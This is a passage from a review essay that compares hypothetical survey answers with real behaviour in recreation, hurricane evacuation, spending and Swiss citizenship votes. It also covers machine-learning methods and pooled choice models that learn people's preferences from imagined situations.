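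Some of the climbers would probably have stayed away anyway. The researchers chose people who had recently been to the park, and someone who travels a long way to climb there one winter may go somewhere else the next. The forecasts do not account for this, because they start from the trips each climber had made and add or subtract the change the climber predicted.

Cavlovic and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the results support the use of such predictions. They tested only whether the estimated value of access to climbers fell as more of the park closed, which is a weaker requirement than an accurate forecast. The value fell by $687 per climber per season for the two imagined closures and by $1,276 for the real one. The journal version, *Testing the Validity of Contingent Behavior Trip Responses* (2002), added a second statistical model and also found that climbers responded to the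 extent of the closure. Whitehead describes the real changes as similar to the hypothetical ones, but that is hard to reconcile with the 2001 averages unless the extra rules kept many climbers away.

The climbers at least seem to have answered honestly. Those who knew about the managers' plans had a reason to exaggerate how many trips they would cancel, but Cavlovic and colleagues found no sign that they did.

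### Visits to lakes and parks

It would have helped to ask the climbers how many trips they would make next season if nothing changed. The Iowa Lakes Survey asked a similar question in 2004. It covered 131 lakes and recorded people's trips that year, the trips they expected to make in 2005 if the lakes stayed the same, and the trips they would make if some of the lakes improved. Subtracting the trips expected without improvements from those expected with them removes any general optimism about next year's trips, as comparing two of Rosa's predictions would. Researchers can also check whether people respond to imagined improvements as they do to real differences between lakes. This tests consistency but doesn't show what people do when a lake they know improves.

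The other early study with the same respondents is Loomis's *An investigation into the reliability of intended visitation behavior* (1993). Loomis asked visitors to a lake how often they would come and how long they would stay at three water levels, and interviewed them again eight months later. Their answers were fairly stable. How long people actually stayed on a later trip was also statistically indistinguishable from how long they had intended to stay at a similar water level.

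The result about length of stay is the more useful of the two because it involves real behaviour, but it covers only people who came back. In the experiments on steak and salmon, people were better at choosing between products than at predicting whether they would buy one at all. Here, too, people may be better at predicting how long they would stay than whether they would come back. Rosa may know how long she would spend in the kitchen on a day when she baked and still be wrong about how many days she would bake.

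Loomis and Richardson (2006) compared two forecasts of how climate change would affect visits to a national park, one based on visitors' stated intentions and the other on how past visits had varied with the weather. The two estimates of the change in visits were within 12% of each other. This agreement gives some support to the visitors' answers, but both methods could be wrong in the same direction, and neither forecast could be checked yet because the predicted climate had not occurred.

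### Leaving home before a hurricane

Whitehead's own study had a clearer outcome. In August 1998 Hurricane Bonnie hit North Carolina, and the following January researchers telephoned 1,029 households in the state's coastal counties. They asked whether people had left home for somewhere safer during Bonnie and whether they would do so for another hurricane. Each household heard a description of one imagined storm, from category 1 (minimal) to category 5 (catastrophic), including its wind speed and the expected rise in sea level. The researchers asked anyone who said they would stay whether they would leave under a voluntary evacuation order, and then under a mandatory one.

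Two hurricanes threatened the same coast within eight or nine months. Dennis approached as a category 1 storm. Floyd approached as a category 4 and weakened to a category 3 as it reached the state. Early in 2000, the researchers reinterviewed 565 of the original respondents, and 490 gave complete answers. Of these, 14% had left home for Dennis and 34% for Floyd.

A statistical model based on the hypothetical answers predicted that 22% would evacuate for a category 1 storm, more than 1.5 times the share that left for Dennis. The model predicted that 31% would evacuate for Floyd if people treated it as a category 3 storm, and about 48% if they treated it as a category 4. The category 3 forecast was very accurate and the category 4 forecast was poor, but the survey cannot show which category people thought they were facing.

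Whitehead also used what people had done during Bonnie to correct for their general readiness to say that they would leave. This cut the error for Dennis to about a fifth. It also greatly improved the forecast that treated Floyd as a category 4 storm, but it made the forecast that treated Floyd as a category 3 storm about 8 points too low. Treating Floyd as halfway between the two gave 31%, close to the real figure. Whitehead calls this solution ad hoc and warns that a researcher who already knows the right answer has an easier task than one who has to forecast it.

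A referee for the journal objected that people who had just decided whether to flee one hurricane could easily say what they would do in the next. Whitehead replied that only 46% of households had an evacuation plan after Bonnie, so leaving was not a routine decision for many of them. The people who were interviewed a second time had also been less likely to leave home during Bonnie (22%) than those the researchers could not interview again (31%).

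### Spending extra money

Colarieti, Mei and Stantcheva (2025), in *The How and Why of Household Reactions to Income Shocks*, tested hypothetical answers against earlier studies of how households responded to real changes in income, so they didn't have to wait for the imagined changes to happen. They described similar changes to new respondents and asked what they would do. For example, they asked employed people to imagine losing their job, and with it nearly 30% of a year's pay. Others imagined a tax refund of $2,500 or a tax payment of $1,500. The table compares their average answers with the earlier estimates of real behaviour, in cents per dollar gained or lost.

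| Imagined change | Response | Estimate from real behaviour | Hypothetical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing a job | Cut in spending | 53 | 59 |
| Tax refund | Extra spending in the first 30 days | 7.0 | 9.1 |
| Tax refund | Extra spending in the next 30 days | 3.0 | 9.6 |
| Tax payment | Cut in spending in the 30 days before it | 0.1 | 4.4 |
| Tax payment | Cut in spending in the 30 days after it | 0.1 | 2.6 |

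Colarieti and colleagues say the answers closely match real behaviour, which they attribute to how familiar such decisions are. The match is good for job loss and for the first month after a refund. But people said they would spend three times as much of the refund in the second month as real households did. On a $2,500 refund, the answers imply about $470 of extra spending over two months, compared with about $250 in the bank data. People also said they would cut back to pay a tax bill, but real households hardly changed their spending. The researchers say some of the differences arise because the earlier study covered other years and households with more ready cash.

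They also asked people how they had used the American government's first pandemic payment to households. On average, people said they had spent half of it, which is close to estimates from bank and card records. According to Colarieti and colleagues, Parker and Souleles (2019) found that households' reports of what they spent from the 2008 tax rebates agreed well with estimates from their spending records. These results suggest that people can report their spending accurately, but reporting what they did with a cheque is easier than predicting what they would do with one.

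Estimates of how much people spent from real rebates vary so much that it is hard to say what a correct prediction would be. According to Colarieti and colleagues' summary, a 2013 study found that households spent between 50% and 90% of their 2008 rebates within three months, while a 2025 study of the same rebates found about 28%. When Colarieti and colleagues asked people how much of an unexpected $1,000 they would spend in the first three months, the average answer was 16%. An earlier survey about $500 found only 7%. This suggests that people may understate how quickly they would spend extra money, but the comparison is loose because the rebates arrived during a recession, unlike the imagined money. Over a full year, the average answer rises to 42%, fairly close to what Norwegian lottery winners spent in their first year, which was about half.

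### Swiss votes on citizenship

Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, had an unusually precise record of real choices. Until 2003, some Swiss towns held secret ballots on whether to give citizenship to individual immigrants. Voters received a leaflet with details such as each applicant's age, sex, origin, education and language skills. The researchers therefore knew what voters had been told and could put the same information in a survey.

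In 2014 they surveyed 1,979 citizens from these towns and analysed the answers of those aged 30 or over who said they had voted in such ballots. Each person made ten decisions about invented applicants in one of five formats. Two formats showed one applicant at a time, either in a short paragraph much like the leaflets or in a table of characteristics. Two more showed a pair of applicants in the same ways. The fifth showed a pair in a table, and people had to choose one.

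Origin had the strongest influence on the real votes. Applicants from Turkey and Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The format that showed two applicants in a table, without forcing a choice between them, reproduced this penalty almost exactly. Across all 21 effects compared, its average error was 2 points and its largest was 9. The single-paragraph format did much worse, although it looked most like the leaflets. With it, the researchers could not distinguish any effect of origin from zero.

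Even the best format predicted that voters would reject 21% of applicants, when they actually rejected 37%. In the terms of Fitzgerald's model, people's answers had a large error in the level and usually only a small one in the effects. This supports asking Rosa for two predictions, one with free bread and one without, and relying on the difference. Showing her the two mornings side by side may also help.

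Hainmueller and colleagues think the paired formats worked better because people paid more attention. People who saw pairs took about 60% longer, and fewer of them accepted every applicant (56% with the paired table, compared with 72% with the single paragraph). But they also judged twice as many applicants, so they spent less time on each one and had more chances to reject someone. The researchers say their study was not designed to determine the cause. Another possibility is that some people accepted everyone to seem fair.

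The choice of respondents mattered more than the format. When students and staff at a university in Zurich took the forced-choice version, the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants disappeared, and the estimate of one effect was off by 28 points. So someone who wants to know what home bakers would do with free bread should not ask whoever is easiest to reach.

### Familiarity, delay and detail

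In the table below, a dash means that the comparison was between averages.

| Change | Familiar to those asked? | Same people answered and acted? | Average answer and real figure | Accuracy for individual cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing climbing areas | The park was, but not the restrictions | Yes | 3.9 trips with two areas closed; 1.3 with three closed | – |
| Water level of a lake | Yes | Yes | No clear difference in length of stay | – |
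| Hurricane Dennis | Yes | Yes | 22% and 14% leave home | – |
| Hurricane Floyd | Less so | Yes | 31% or 48%, and 34% leave home | – |
| Tax refund | Yes | No | 19 and 10 cents per dollar spent in 60 days | – |
| Losing a job | To some | No | Spending falls by 59 and 53 cents per dollar lost | – |
| Citizenship applications | Yes | Not matched | 21% and 37% rejected | Correlation of 0.44 for applicants, none for voters |

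Familiarity with a situation explains less than one might expect about how well people predict their own behavior. Coastal households had far more experience of weak hurricanes than of strong ones, but they clearly overstated how readily they would leave for a weak one. Most people have received a tax refund, and they still overstated what they would spend in the second month. Perhaps familiarity helps only when people have lived through the changed situation. The climbers knew the park well but had never visited it under the new rules, and Rosa has long experience of baking but knows little about living with free bread.

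The time between the question and the event doesn't explain the pattern either. The Swiss survey came more than ten years after the last votes and still recovered most of the effects, apparently because attitudes to immigration had changed little. How far ahead people have to predict may matter more. The answers about refunds were less accurate for the second month than for the first, and the predictions in Araña and León's market-share study, described earlier, also became less accurate over time.

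There is better evidence that forecasts are more accurate when the question matches the real change. The Swiss researchers used the same facts that voters had seen, and their best format closely reproduced the effects of those facts. The Hueco Tanks survey left out a third closure and several rules, and its forecast was far too high. Whitehead mentions a study of pheasant-hunting fees in Oregon that had the same problem, because the policy changed after the survey. But the single-paragraph format in the Swiss study did badly even though it contained all the right facts. The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one difference.

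The last column, which matters most for Rosa, is nearly empty. The Swiss correlation of 0.44 measures how well the survey ranked applicants by their share of "no" votes. The survey did well, since even a model fitted to the real votes reached only 0.58, but the ballots were secret, so nobody could check whether any particular voter had predicted their own vote. In the hurricane study, people who had left home during Bonnie were more likely to say they would leave next time, even after Whitehead allowed for their housing, evacuation orders and other circumstances. But they answered after Bonnie, so they may have been describing what they had just done.

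Some policies depend on which people act as well as how many, and a survey could predict the number perfectly without predicting who they are. *Suit the action to the word, the word to the action* (Kesternich, Heiss and colleagues, 2013) studied hypothetical choices and real decisions in Medicare Part D, the American programme that covers prescription drugs for older people. It also explored whether hypothetical choices alone could predict adverse selection, which occurs when the people who expect the highest bills are the most likely to buy insurance.

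### Why published comparisons may look too good

Researchers have several ways to find agreement between a survey and later behavior. They can choose which earlier study to compare with their survey, and the estimates for the 2008 rebates show how much that choice can matter. They can choose a correction after seeing the result, as Whitehead openly did. They can also treat the lack of a statistically significant difference as agreement, although a small sample can hide a large error. If a forecast fails, a researcher can reasonably blame a change in the policy and may never publish the comparison, so the number of such failures is unknown.

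Some results are less favourable. *Using Economic Experiments to Assess the Validity of Stated Preference Contingent Behavior* describes an experiment in which people overstated the quantities they would choose. In *Hypothetically Nudging* (2023), an early report on the nudge experiments described above, Gandhi, Kiyawat and colleagues called hypothetical answers "misleading, noisy measures" of real changes in behaviour. They also cite a review in which a third of nudge studies were hypothetical and a fifth of the papers contained no real behaviour.

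## Experiments in which machines learn from imagined situations

The researchers who surveyed climbers and coastal households asked about changes that were already likely. A program learning what someone wants can choose its own questions, and because the situations are imaginary, it can choose from far more of them than anyone could build. Computer scientists have developed methods for finding the most useful question and have tested them mainly on robots and simple video games.

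### Finding a question that separates the explanations

The program starts with several candidate reward functions and a probability for each. It searches for an imagined environment in which the best behaviour depends on which candidate is correct. The person answers a question about that environment, and the program uses the answer to update the probabilities. Kleine Buening and colleagues used a similar search in their maze experiments, but their expert had to act in the environments it found.

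Suppose Rosa's assistant considers the same three explanations as before: she wants only the bread (10 points for the loaf, −2 for the work), only the baking (8 for the work), or both (3 for the work, 5 for the loaf). It gives them probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%. Getting up at four instead of six would subtract another 5 points. The table shows what she would do on three imagined mornings.

| Imagined morning | Wants only bread | Wants only to bake | Wants both |
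|---|---|---|---|
| Her present kitchen | Bakes | Bakes | Bakes |
| Free bread | Stops | Bakes | Bakes |
| Free bread, and baking means getting up at four | Stops | Bakes | Stops |

Asking about her present kitchen is useless because all three explanations predict the same answer. To compare the other two questions, the assistant can calculate how much each would reduce its uncertainty on average:

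information gain = H(before) − average H(after the answer)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. If Rosa always answers correctly, the assistant gains 0.72 bits by asking about free bread and 0.97 by asking about getting up at four, so it should ask about getting up at four. If she says she would still bake, she wants only to bake. If she says she would stop, there is a one in three chance that she wants only bread and a two in three chance that she wants both. Asking about free bread would then show which is true.

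Suppose Rosa is worse at predicting what she would do on stranger mornings, so that 90% of her answers about free bread would be right but only 70% of her answers about getting up at four. Asking about free bread then gains 0.36 bits and asking about getting up at four gains 0.11, so the assistant should ask about free bread instead. An assistant that treats all answers as equally reliable will tend to choose unusual situations because they separate the explanations best. But people may have particular trouble imagining those situations.

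### Questions made from scratch

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early method of this kind, ReQueST, and illustrated it with the trolley problem. Suppose a program has seen only cases where one track is empty or the train is already heading for the smaller group. Someone who wants to save as many people as possible and someone who refuses to harm anyone by diverting the train would agree in all these cases. The program should therefore ask about the rarer case where the train is heading for the larger group and the other track also has people on it.

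ReQueST first learns from recorded movements how an environment works and which sequences of events are likely in it. It then generates short sequences, and a user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels, and their average prediction is the reward function.

The program composes a separate sequence for each of four criteria. One sequence maximises disagreement between the networks, so the user's answer is likely to change at least some of their predictions. Another maximises predicted reward, which lets the user correct behaviour that the program wrongly rates as good. A third minimises predicted reward to find dangerous situations, which are rare in ordinary records. The last is as different as possible from everything the user has already labelled.

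Left to itself, such a search can produce sequences that make no sense to a person. Reddy and colleagues therefore penalise unlikely ones. The program chooses the sequence τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J(τ) is its score on one of the four criteria, p(τ) is how likely the sequence is in the real environment, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is zero, the user may not understand the question. If it is very large, the program can ask only about ordinary events.

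The best value of λ depended on the task. In one test, a program had to reach a goal on a map without entering a trap. It trained from a corner where it rarely came near the trap, then started the test from the opposite corner, close to the trap. With no penalty, ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position and never entered the trap. Programs that could ask only about what happened during training learned nothing about the trap and failed 75% of the time. Reddy and colleagues designed this task as a check on the method, so the size of the advantage is weak evidence about other tasks. In a car-racing game, where training and test conditions were the same, the strictest realism worked best.

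They also tested ReQueST on the navigation task and on recognising handwritten digits with the same conditions as in training. In these tests, it did no better than the simpler methods and sometimes did worse. Imagined situations are therefore most useful when the future will differ from the past, as Rosa's would if the deliveries began.

All the users in these experiments were simulated. They applied a known reward function to every step, so they could not get tired, misunderstand a question or try to look good. The experiments therefore measured how useful the questions would be if the answers were right. They could not measure one of the main benefits of the realism penalty, which is that it helps people understand what they are judging.

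### A test with human raters

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the simulated users with paid contractors. The program had to collect three apples in a simulated three-dimensional arena. One apple was behind a gate that opened when the program stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, and falling off the edge counted as unsafe.

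Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena, which gave the program enough data to learn to generate realistic video of it. The program then made short clips of imagined behaviour. A contractor watched each clip and drew a curve showing how good the situation was from moment to moment. Rating 700 clips took only about ten hours, and clips beyond the first 250 or so made little difference.

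In the arena without walls, the method led to between a third and a twentieth as many falls during training as a standard trial-and-error method. The contractors caused all of its falls by accident while exploring. The trained program collected two apples on average. The standard method collected all three, but only after more than 900 falls.

Rahtz and colleagues told the contractors to draw a reward curve that rose as the program approached an apple and was negative near the edge, so the contractors weren't expressing their own preferences. Being near an apple is only a means to eating it, and a program that maximised these rewards would have walked up to an apple and stayed there, like the program that kneads forever. The researchers prevented this with a large bonus, written in code, for making a nearby apple disappear. So the experiment shows that people can usefully judge imagined clips,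 but it didn't test whether their judgements separate means from ends.

### Searching environments and rewards together

A person could answer ReQueST's questions without comparing anything. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, instead ask which of two imagined behaviours the person prefers, and choose both the environment and the behaviours. The name stands for counterfactual reasoning and environment design. Their method assumes that the total reward for a behaviour is a weighted sum of its features:

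R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

For a delivery robot, the features φ might be the length of a route and how much of it crosses grass or asphalt. The weights w measure how much the person cares about each feature, and the program has to learn them.

The program runs one search inside another. The inner search takes one environment and draws many possible sets of weights from the program's current probability distribution. It keeps a few that differ as much as possible, works out the best behaviour for each, and finds the pair of behaviours whose comparison would give the most information. The outer search repeats this for different environments, using the results so far to choose the next one. It favours environments that seem likely to be informative and those it has little information about. The person sees only the most informative pair from all the environments tried.

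For Rosa, the inner search would work out what she should do when bread is free, both if she loved baking and if she only wanted to eat. The outer search would vary the price of bread, the hour of the alarm and the speed of the oven. The assistant would then show her two mornings and ask which she preferred.

Tung and colleagues tested CRED on three tasks, with ten simulated users in each. They measured accuracy as the correlation between the true and learned rewards over a range of possible features, where 1 means the two follow the same pattern perfectly.

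| Simulated task | What the program could change | Final correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | Strength of the wind | 0.998 |
| Carrying coffee across a table | Positions of objects | 0.979 |
| Delivering food | Surfaces of streets | 0.906 |

The correlation passed 0.95 within four questions in the landing task and ten in the coffee task. A rival method, which built its comparisons around the program's current best guess, levelled off at about 0.6. Removing either the search over environments or the search over possible weights made CRED slower or less accurate.

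Random environments usually worked less well than chosen ones, except in the delivery task, where random routes through random environments were competitive. Those routes didn't have to reach the customer, so they covered a wider variety of surfaces. They were fine for simulated users, but people found them harder to compare.

### The study with 25 people

Tung and colleagues then recruited 25 people on a university campus. Each person compared six pairs of routes for the coffee task and six for the delivery task, using CRED and two other methods. The table gives the median correlation between the rewards each method learned and those the researchers treated as correct.

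| Method | Coffee task | Delivery task |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random routes in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Routes based on the current best guess | 0.51 | 0.38 |

CRED's advantages were all statistically significant except its lead over random routes in the coffee task. Participants also found CRED's comparisons easier and less mentally demanding.

The researchers, not the participants, decided which rewards counted as correct. They told participants to prefer routes that kept the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt, and mentioned that crossing grass might waste energy. They then scored the answers against fixed weights, such as −5 for asphalt, −2 for grass and −1 for the length of the route. When a few results in the coffee task were far from the rest, the researchers suggested that those participants might not have followed the instructions.

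This is a reasonable way to test whether a program can recover a preference from a few comparisons. But it can't detect hypothetical bias, because participants were following instructions, so the researchers couldn't measure any difference between what they said they wanted and what they really wanted. Someone who would let a robot carry coffee over her own laptop could still score perfectly. Some of the lower scores in the delivery task may have come from people who understood the instructions but weighed grass against distance differently from the researchers.

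A high correlation can also hide an error that matters. In an earlier example, Rosa counted a pleasure of 4 as 5.4 and a burden of 6 as 4.2, and wrongly said she would go on baking. If pleasure and effort vary independently and by equal amounts across the imagined mornings, the correlation between her true rewards and the mistaken ones is still 0.95. A program that learned the mistaken rewards would keep buying flour for her when she was about to stop baking. If Rosa exaggerated every pleasure and every burden by the same percentage, the correlation would be 1.

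*Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025), an earlier account of the method, assumes that the program already has a list of the features that matter and that the person's true rewards stay the same in new environments. Learning from real changes requires the same two assumptions. If the quiet of Rosa's kitchen is not on the list, the search will not produce a question about it until someone finds the missing feature.

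### Interviews by language models

One way to learn people's preferences is to ask more open questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 interview people for up to five minutes. In one format, the model made up specific cases and asked people to judge them. In another it asked yes-or-no questions, and in a third it asked open questions, such as what hobbies people enjoyed and why.

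The study had 388 participants and covered three subjects: which articles people would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. After the interview, each person judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 predicted those judgements from the transcript. For comparison, some participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences instead of being interviewed.

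The interviews did better than the written paragraphs in most comparisons, though many of the differences were too small to be statistically reliable with 20 to 30 people in each group. Yes-or-no questions did better on all three subjects. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and Li and colleagues found no sign that talking to the model had changed participants' preferences.

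Made-up cases help because people often forget exceptions to their own rules. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". For email addresses, the written paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information, although that may have been chance. Similarly, if Rosa says she bakes because shop bread is poor, an interviewer could ask what she would do on a morning when a friend has left a good loaf.

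GPT-4 had no explicit record of what remained uncertain. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) combined a language model with a program that tracks uncertainty and uses it to select questions. The combination chose more useful comparisons than the language model alone, and predicted people's preferences better from the same answers. However, the tracking program could not use answers to open questions, which are most likely to reveal a missing feature.

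Participants in Li and colleagues' study expressed their own preferences, which is an advantage over the robot studies. But the researchers compared the participants' answers with other answers they gave a few minutes later. If someone told the interviewer that she likes long articles about science, then said she would read a particular one but never opened it, the study would still count it as correct to predict that she would read it.

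### Stating preferences or showing them

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared written preferences with real choices. They asked 267 American adults to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then write instructions for an AI system that would make similar choices for them. Later the participants chose from 13 new pairs themselves. Their payment could depend on their own choices or the system's, so they had a reason to take both tasks seriously.

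Ellis and Huang then had Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, predict each person's later choices from different kinds of information.

| Information about the person | Later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Their written instructions | 71% |
| A description the model wrote from their 13 choices | 73% |
| Their 13 choices | 74% |
| Their 13 choices, analysed with a standard economic model instead | 75% |

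The model could predict 65% of choices without any information about the person. The instructions added six percentage points to that and the choices added nine, so the three-point difference between them is modest overall but half the size of the gain from the instructions. GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, gave similar results.

Two earlier choices could be as informative as the instructions if they weren't too easy. Two choices between lotteries where one was plainly better raised accuracy only to 68%. Rosa's ordinary mornings are like those easy choices, since every plausible explanation predicts that she will bake. An observer would learn more from a morning when she had a cold or her sister had brought bread.

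The descriptions that the model wrote from people's choices predicted about as well as the choices themselves, so written instructions did worse largely because people struggled to put their preferences into words. Choices had a greater advantage over written instructions among people whose choices violated expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Among people who showed none of the violations the researchers tested for, choices had no clear advantage.

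People were also poor judges of which method suited them. Choices predicted better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, and the rest were tied. When participants had to decide which of the two the AI system should use, 56% of those without a tie picked the one that worked better for them, which was not clearly better than guessing. Most followed their own beliefs about which would do better, but those beliefs were often wrong. If Rosa insists that her assistant should go by what she says rather than what she does, or the reverse, that is weak evidence about which would serve her better.

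These results don't show that choices are better than hypothetical questions. The participants wrote general instructions, such as advice to favour the highest chance of winning, and nobody asked them what they would choose in a particular imagined lottery. The later choices were also deliberately similar to the earlier ones, which helped a method that relies on past behaviour.

### Asking for another demonstration

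A program can also ask a question to get more informative behaviour. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies people who teach a robot by moving its arm. Someone guiding a cup of coffee across a table may concentrate on keeping it upright and pass a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't thinking about it.

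Their model separates these possibilities by giving each feature two numbers:

P(demonstration) ∝ exp( Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ )

Here φᵢ is a feature, such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention she paid to it. The demonstrations reveal only the product βᵢθᵢ. If she paid no attention to the laptop, βᵢ is zero and her movements give no information about θᵢ, however many times she repeats them.

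The program measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations, because features that people attend to tend to vary less. It compares this with the variation expected from simulated people who did or didn't attend to that feature. A language model can first remove features that are unlikely to matter. The program then names the feature it is uncertain about, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations that take this into account. It learns from all the demonstrations together, giving the new ones more weight on the named feature.

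Rosa's loaves might vary a lot in saltiness. Her assistant could ask her to bake three more while thinking about the salt, and see whether they came out equally salty. If they did, she probably cares about saltiness. But the method only tests for neglected features, so it can't show whether something she does consistently is an end or a means. She may get up at exactly six every day because she loves the early morning or because her daughter has to leave for school at eight.

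Merker and colleagues tried the request on 12 people with a real robot arm. Each person gave demonstrations in three conditions: without guidance, after watching the robot's current attempt, and after hearing which feature it was unsure about. The researchers scored the learned reward functions on a scale where 1 is the full range from the worst to the best movements in a test set. Naming the feature raised the score by 0.021, while the other two conditions lowered it by 0.018 and 0.016.

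The gain depended on giving the new demonstrations extra weight. Without it, the score fell by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. When all three conditions used the same weighting, their differences were no longer statistically significant. Merker and colleagues argue that the extra weight is justified only when the robot has told people what to attend to. People did report concentrating on the feature when the robot named it, whereas those who watched its attempt often misidentified the problem. Participants didn't find the request that named the feature less tiring, and as many preferred watching the robot's attempt as preferred that request.

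The researchers had told participants in advance to keep the cup upright, low, and away from the laptop and people. They also made sure that the robot always named the right feature. The study therefore tested whether a correct request redirects people's attention to a goal they have been given. It didn't test whether the program could find a real person's neglected preference, or whether it would avoid asking about something that person didn't care about.

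### Whose preferences the studies measured

These experiments provide different kinds of evidence depending on who answered and what the researchers used as the right answer.

| Study | Who answered | Standard for a correct result | What success shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | Simulated users | The reward function given to them | The questions are informative if answers are accurate |
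| Rahtz and colleagues | Contractors told what to reward | Apples collected and falls avoided | People can judge imagined clips well enough to train a program |
| CRED simulations | Simulated users | The weights given to them | Choosing environments can reduce the number of questions |
| CRED study | 25 people with assigned preferences | The researchers' weights | A program can recover an assigned preference from people's comparisons |
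| Merker and colleagues | 12 people with assigned goals | The researchers' goals | Naming a neglected feature can redirect attention |
| Li and colleagues | 388 people with their own preferences | Their judgements minutes later | Interviews can predict further answers |
| Ellis and Huang | 267 people with their own preferences | Their later choices, with money at stake | Past choices can predict similar choices better than written instructions |

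None of these studies asked people for their own preferences in an imagined environment and then put the same people in that environment. Such a study would be fairly easy to run with a robot that carries coffee. The researchers could show each participant a picture of a table with two possible routes for the robot and ask which she preferred. They could then arrange a real table to match the picture, put her own laptop on it, and ask her to choose again with the robot carrying a full cup.

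## Methods for combining answers with observed behaviour

An observer who asks Rosa about free bread usually has a record of her ordinary mornings too. The record shows what she does, but only in circumstances she has faced. The observer can ask her about any circumstances, though her answers may be wrong. Transport researchers have combined the two kinds of evidence since about 1990, because they often have to forecast how many people will use a service that does not exist yet.

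### Pooled choice models

Ben-Akiva and Morikawa set out the basic method in *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990), which analysed how commuters choose between ways of travelling. They fitted one statistical model to both real choices and answers. They assumed that people give considerations the same relative weight in both, but allowed the answers to have their own bias and amount of noise. They concluded that commuters' stated intentions can predict behaviour if the model properly corrects for that bias and noise.

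For Rosa, let u be the advantage of baking over staying in bed on a particular morning. It is a weighted sum of circumstances such as the weather, the hour of the alarm and whether there is free bread. The model has two equations:

log [ P(bakes) / P(does not bake) ] = u

log [ P(says yes) / P(says no) ] = μ (u + c)

The weights in u are the same for Rosa's answers and her actions. The constant c is her general readiness to say yes. The scale parameter μ measures how strongly u affects her answers compared with her actions, and it is less than 1 if her answers are noisier than her actions.

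An observer who had only her answers could not work out μ, because doubling it and halving c and all the weights would predict exactly the same answers. Her real choices fix the size of the weights, so μ can then be estimated from the circumstances that appear in both sources. The observer looks for the weights, c and μ that maximise

log L = Σ log P(each real choice) + Σ log P(each answer)

This method counts every choice and every answer as a separate piece of evidence. With 20 mornings and 200 answers, the answers will largely determine the weights unless μ is small. If Rosa's record contains no free bread, the weight on free bread comes entirely from her answers.

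Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada applied the method to a Japanese rail route in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*. Four of the 26 daily trains had high-grade carriages, and the operator wanted to know how many bus and car travellers would switch to rail if more trains had them. Real choices could not show this, so the researchers asked travellers to rank rail, bus and car under the existing service. They also asked bus and car travellers to rank the three again as if there were 13 high-grade trains a day.

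Real choices implied that business travellers would pay about 1,500 yen to save an hour on the main part of the journey, while the survey answers implied about 400. The pooled model gave 560, much closer to the figure from the answers. The scale parameter was 1.33, which was not significantly different from 1, so the answers were about as noisy as the choices. Researchers can't safely use this scale parameter for another survey, because the corresponding ratio ranged from 0.45 to 1.85 in the experiments that Stefani and colleagues collected.

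The pooled model predicted about 290,000 extra rail trips a year, which would raise rail's share of travel from 73.5% to 77.4%. For this forecast, Morikawa and colleagues took the constants from real choices, which removed the effect of any general tendency to answer "rail". But the weight on better carriages could only come from the answers. If drivers overstated how much the carriages would tempt them, the forecast was too high. Because the constants came from existing rail trips, the model was bound to reproduce the number of those trips almost perfectly, as it did.

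### Checking whether the two sources agree

The usual test of whether pooling is justified comes from Swait and Louviere. As SurveyEngine's *RP/SP joint estimation in Apollo*, a software guide, describes it, the researcher fits one model to the real choices, another to the answers and a third to both, then compares how well they fit:

LR = 2 [ log L(choices alone) + log L(answers alone) − log L(pooled) ]

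The separate models always fit at least as well, because their weights can differ. If the true weights are the same, the improvement in fit should be small.

Morikawa and colleagues did not report this test, but it can be calculated from their published figures. The log-likelihoods were −149.25 for the choices, −271.18 for the answers and −427.59 for the pooled model, so LR is about 14.3. The pooled model has three fewer parameters, so if the weights were the same, LR would exceed 7.8 only one time in 20. The test therefore rejects the assumption that they are the same. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this suggests, because the calculation treats the 434 answers as independent even though they came from at most 114 people.

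Passing the test would not have proved that the weights were right, because real choices can also mislead. Suppose Rosa's sister visits mostly in good weather, and Rosa bakes for her. An observer who doesn't know about the sister will think Rosa cares more about the weather than she does. If Rosa also exaggerates the effect of the weather when she answers, the two sources will agree on a weight that is too high.

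A failed test can also be hard to interpret, because Rosa's answers may be noisier than her actions, or she may weigh things differently when she imagines them. In principle, noise shrinks all the weights by the same proportion, while a change in preferences does not. But Davis, Burton and Kragt cite Hess and Rose's warning that when both noise and preferences vary between people, even a model that includes both may fail to separate them.

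Researchers often estimated the scale parameter using standard software written for a different model, the nested logit. *Combining RP and SP data* (Hensher, Rose and Greene, 2007) describes biases in this "trick" and contrasts it with a more flexible model that also accounts for several answers coming from the same person.

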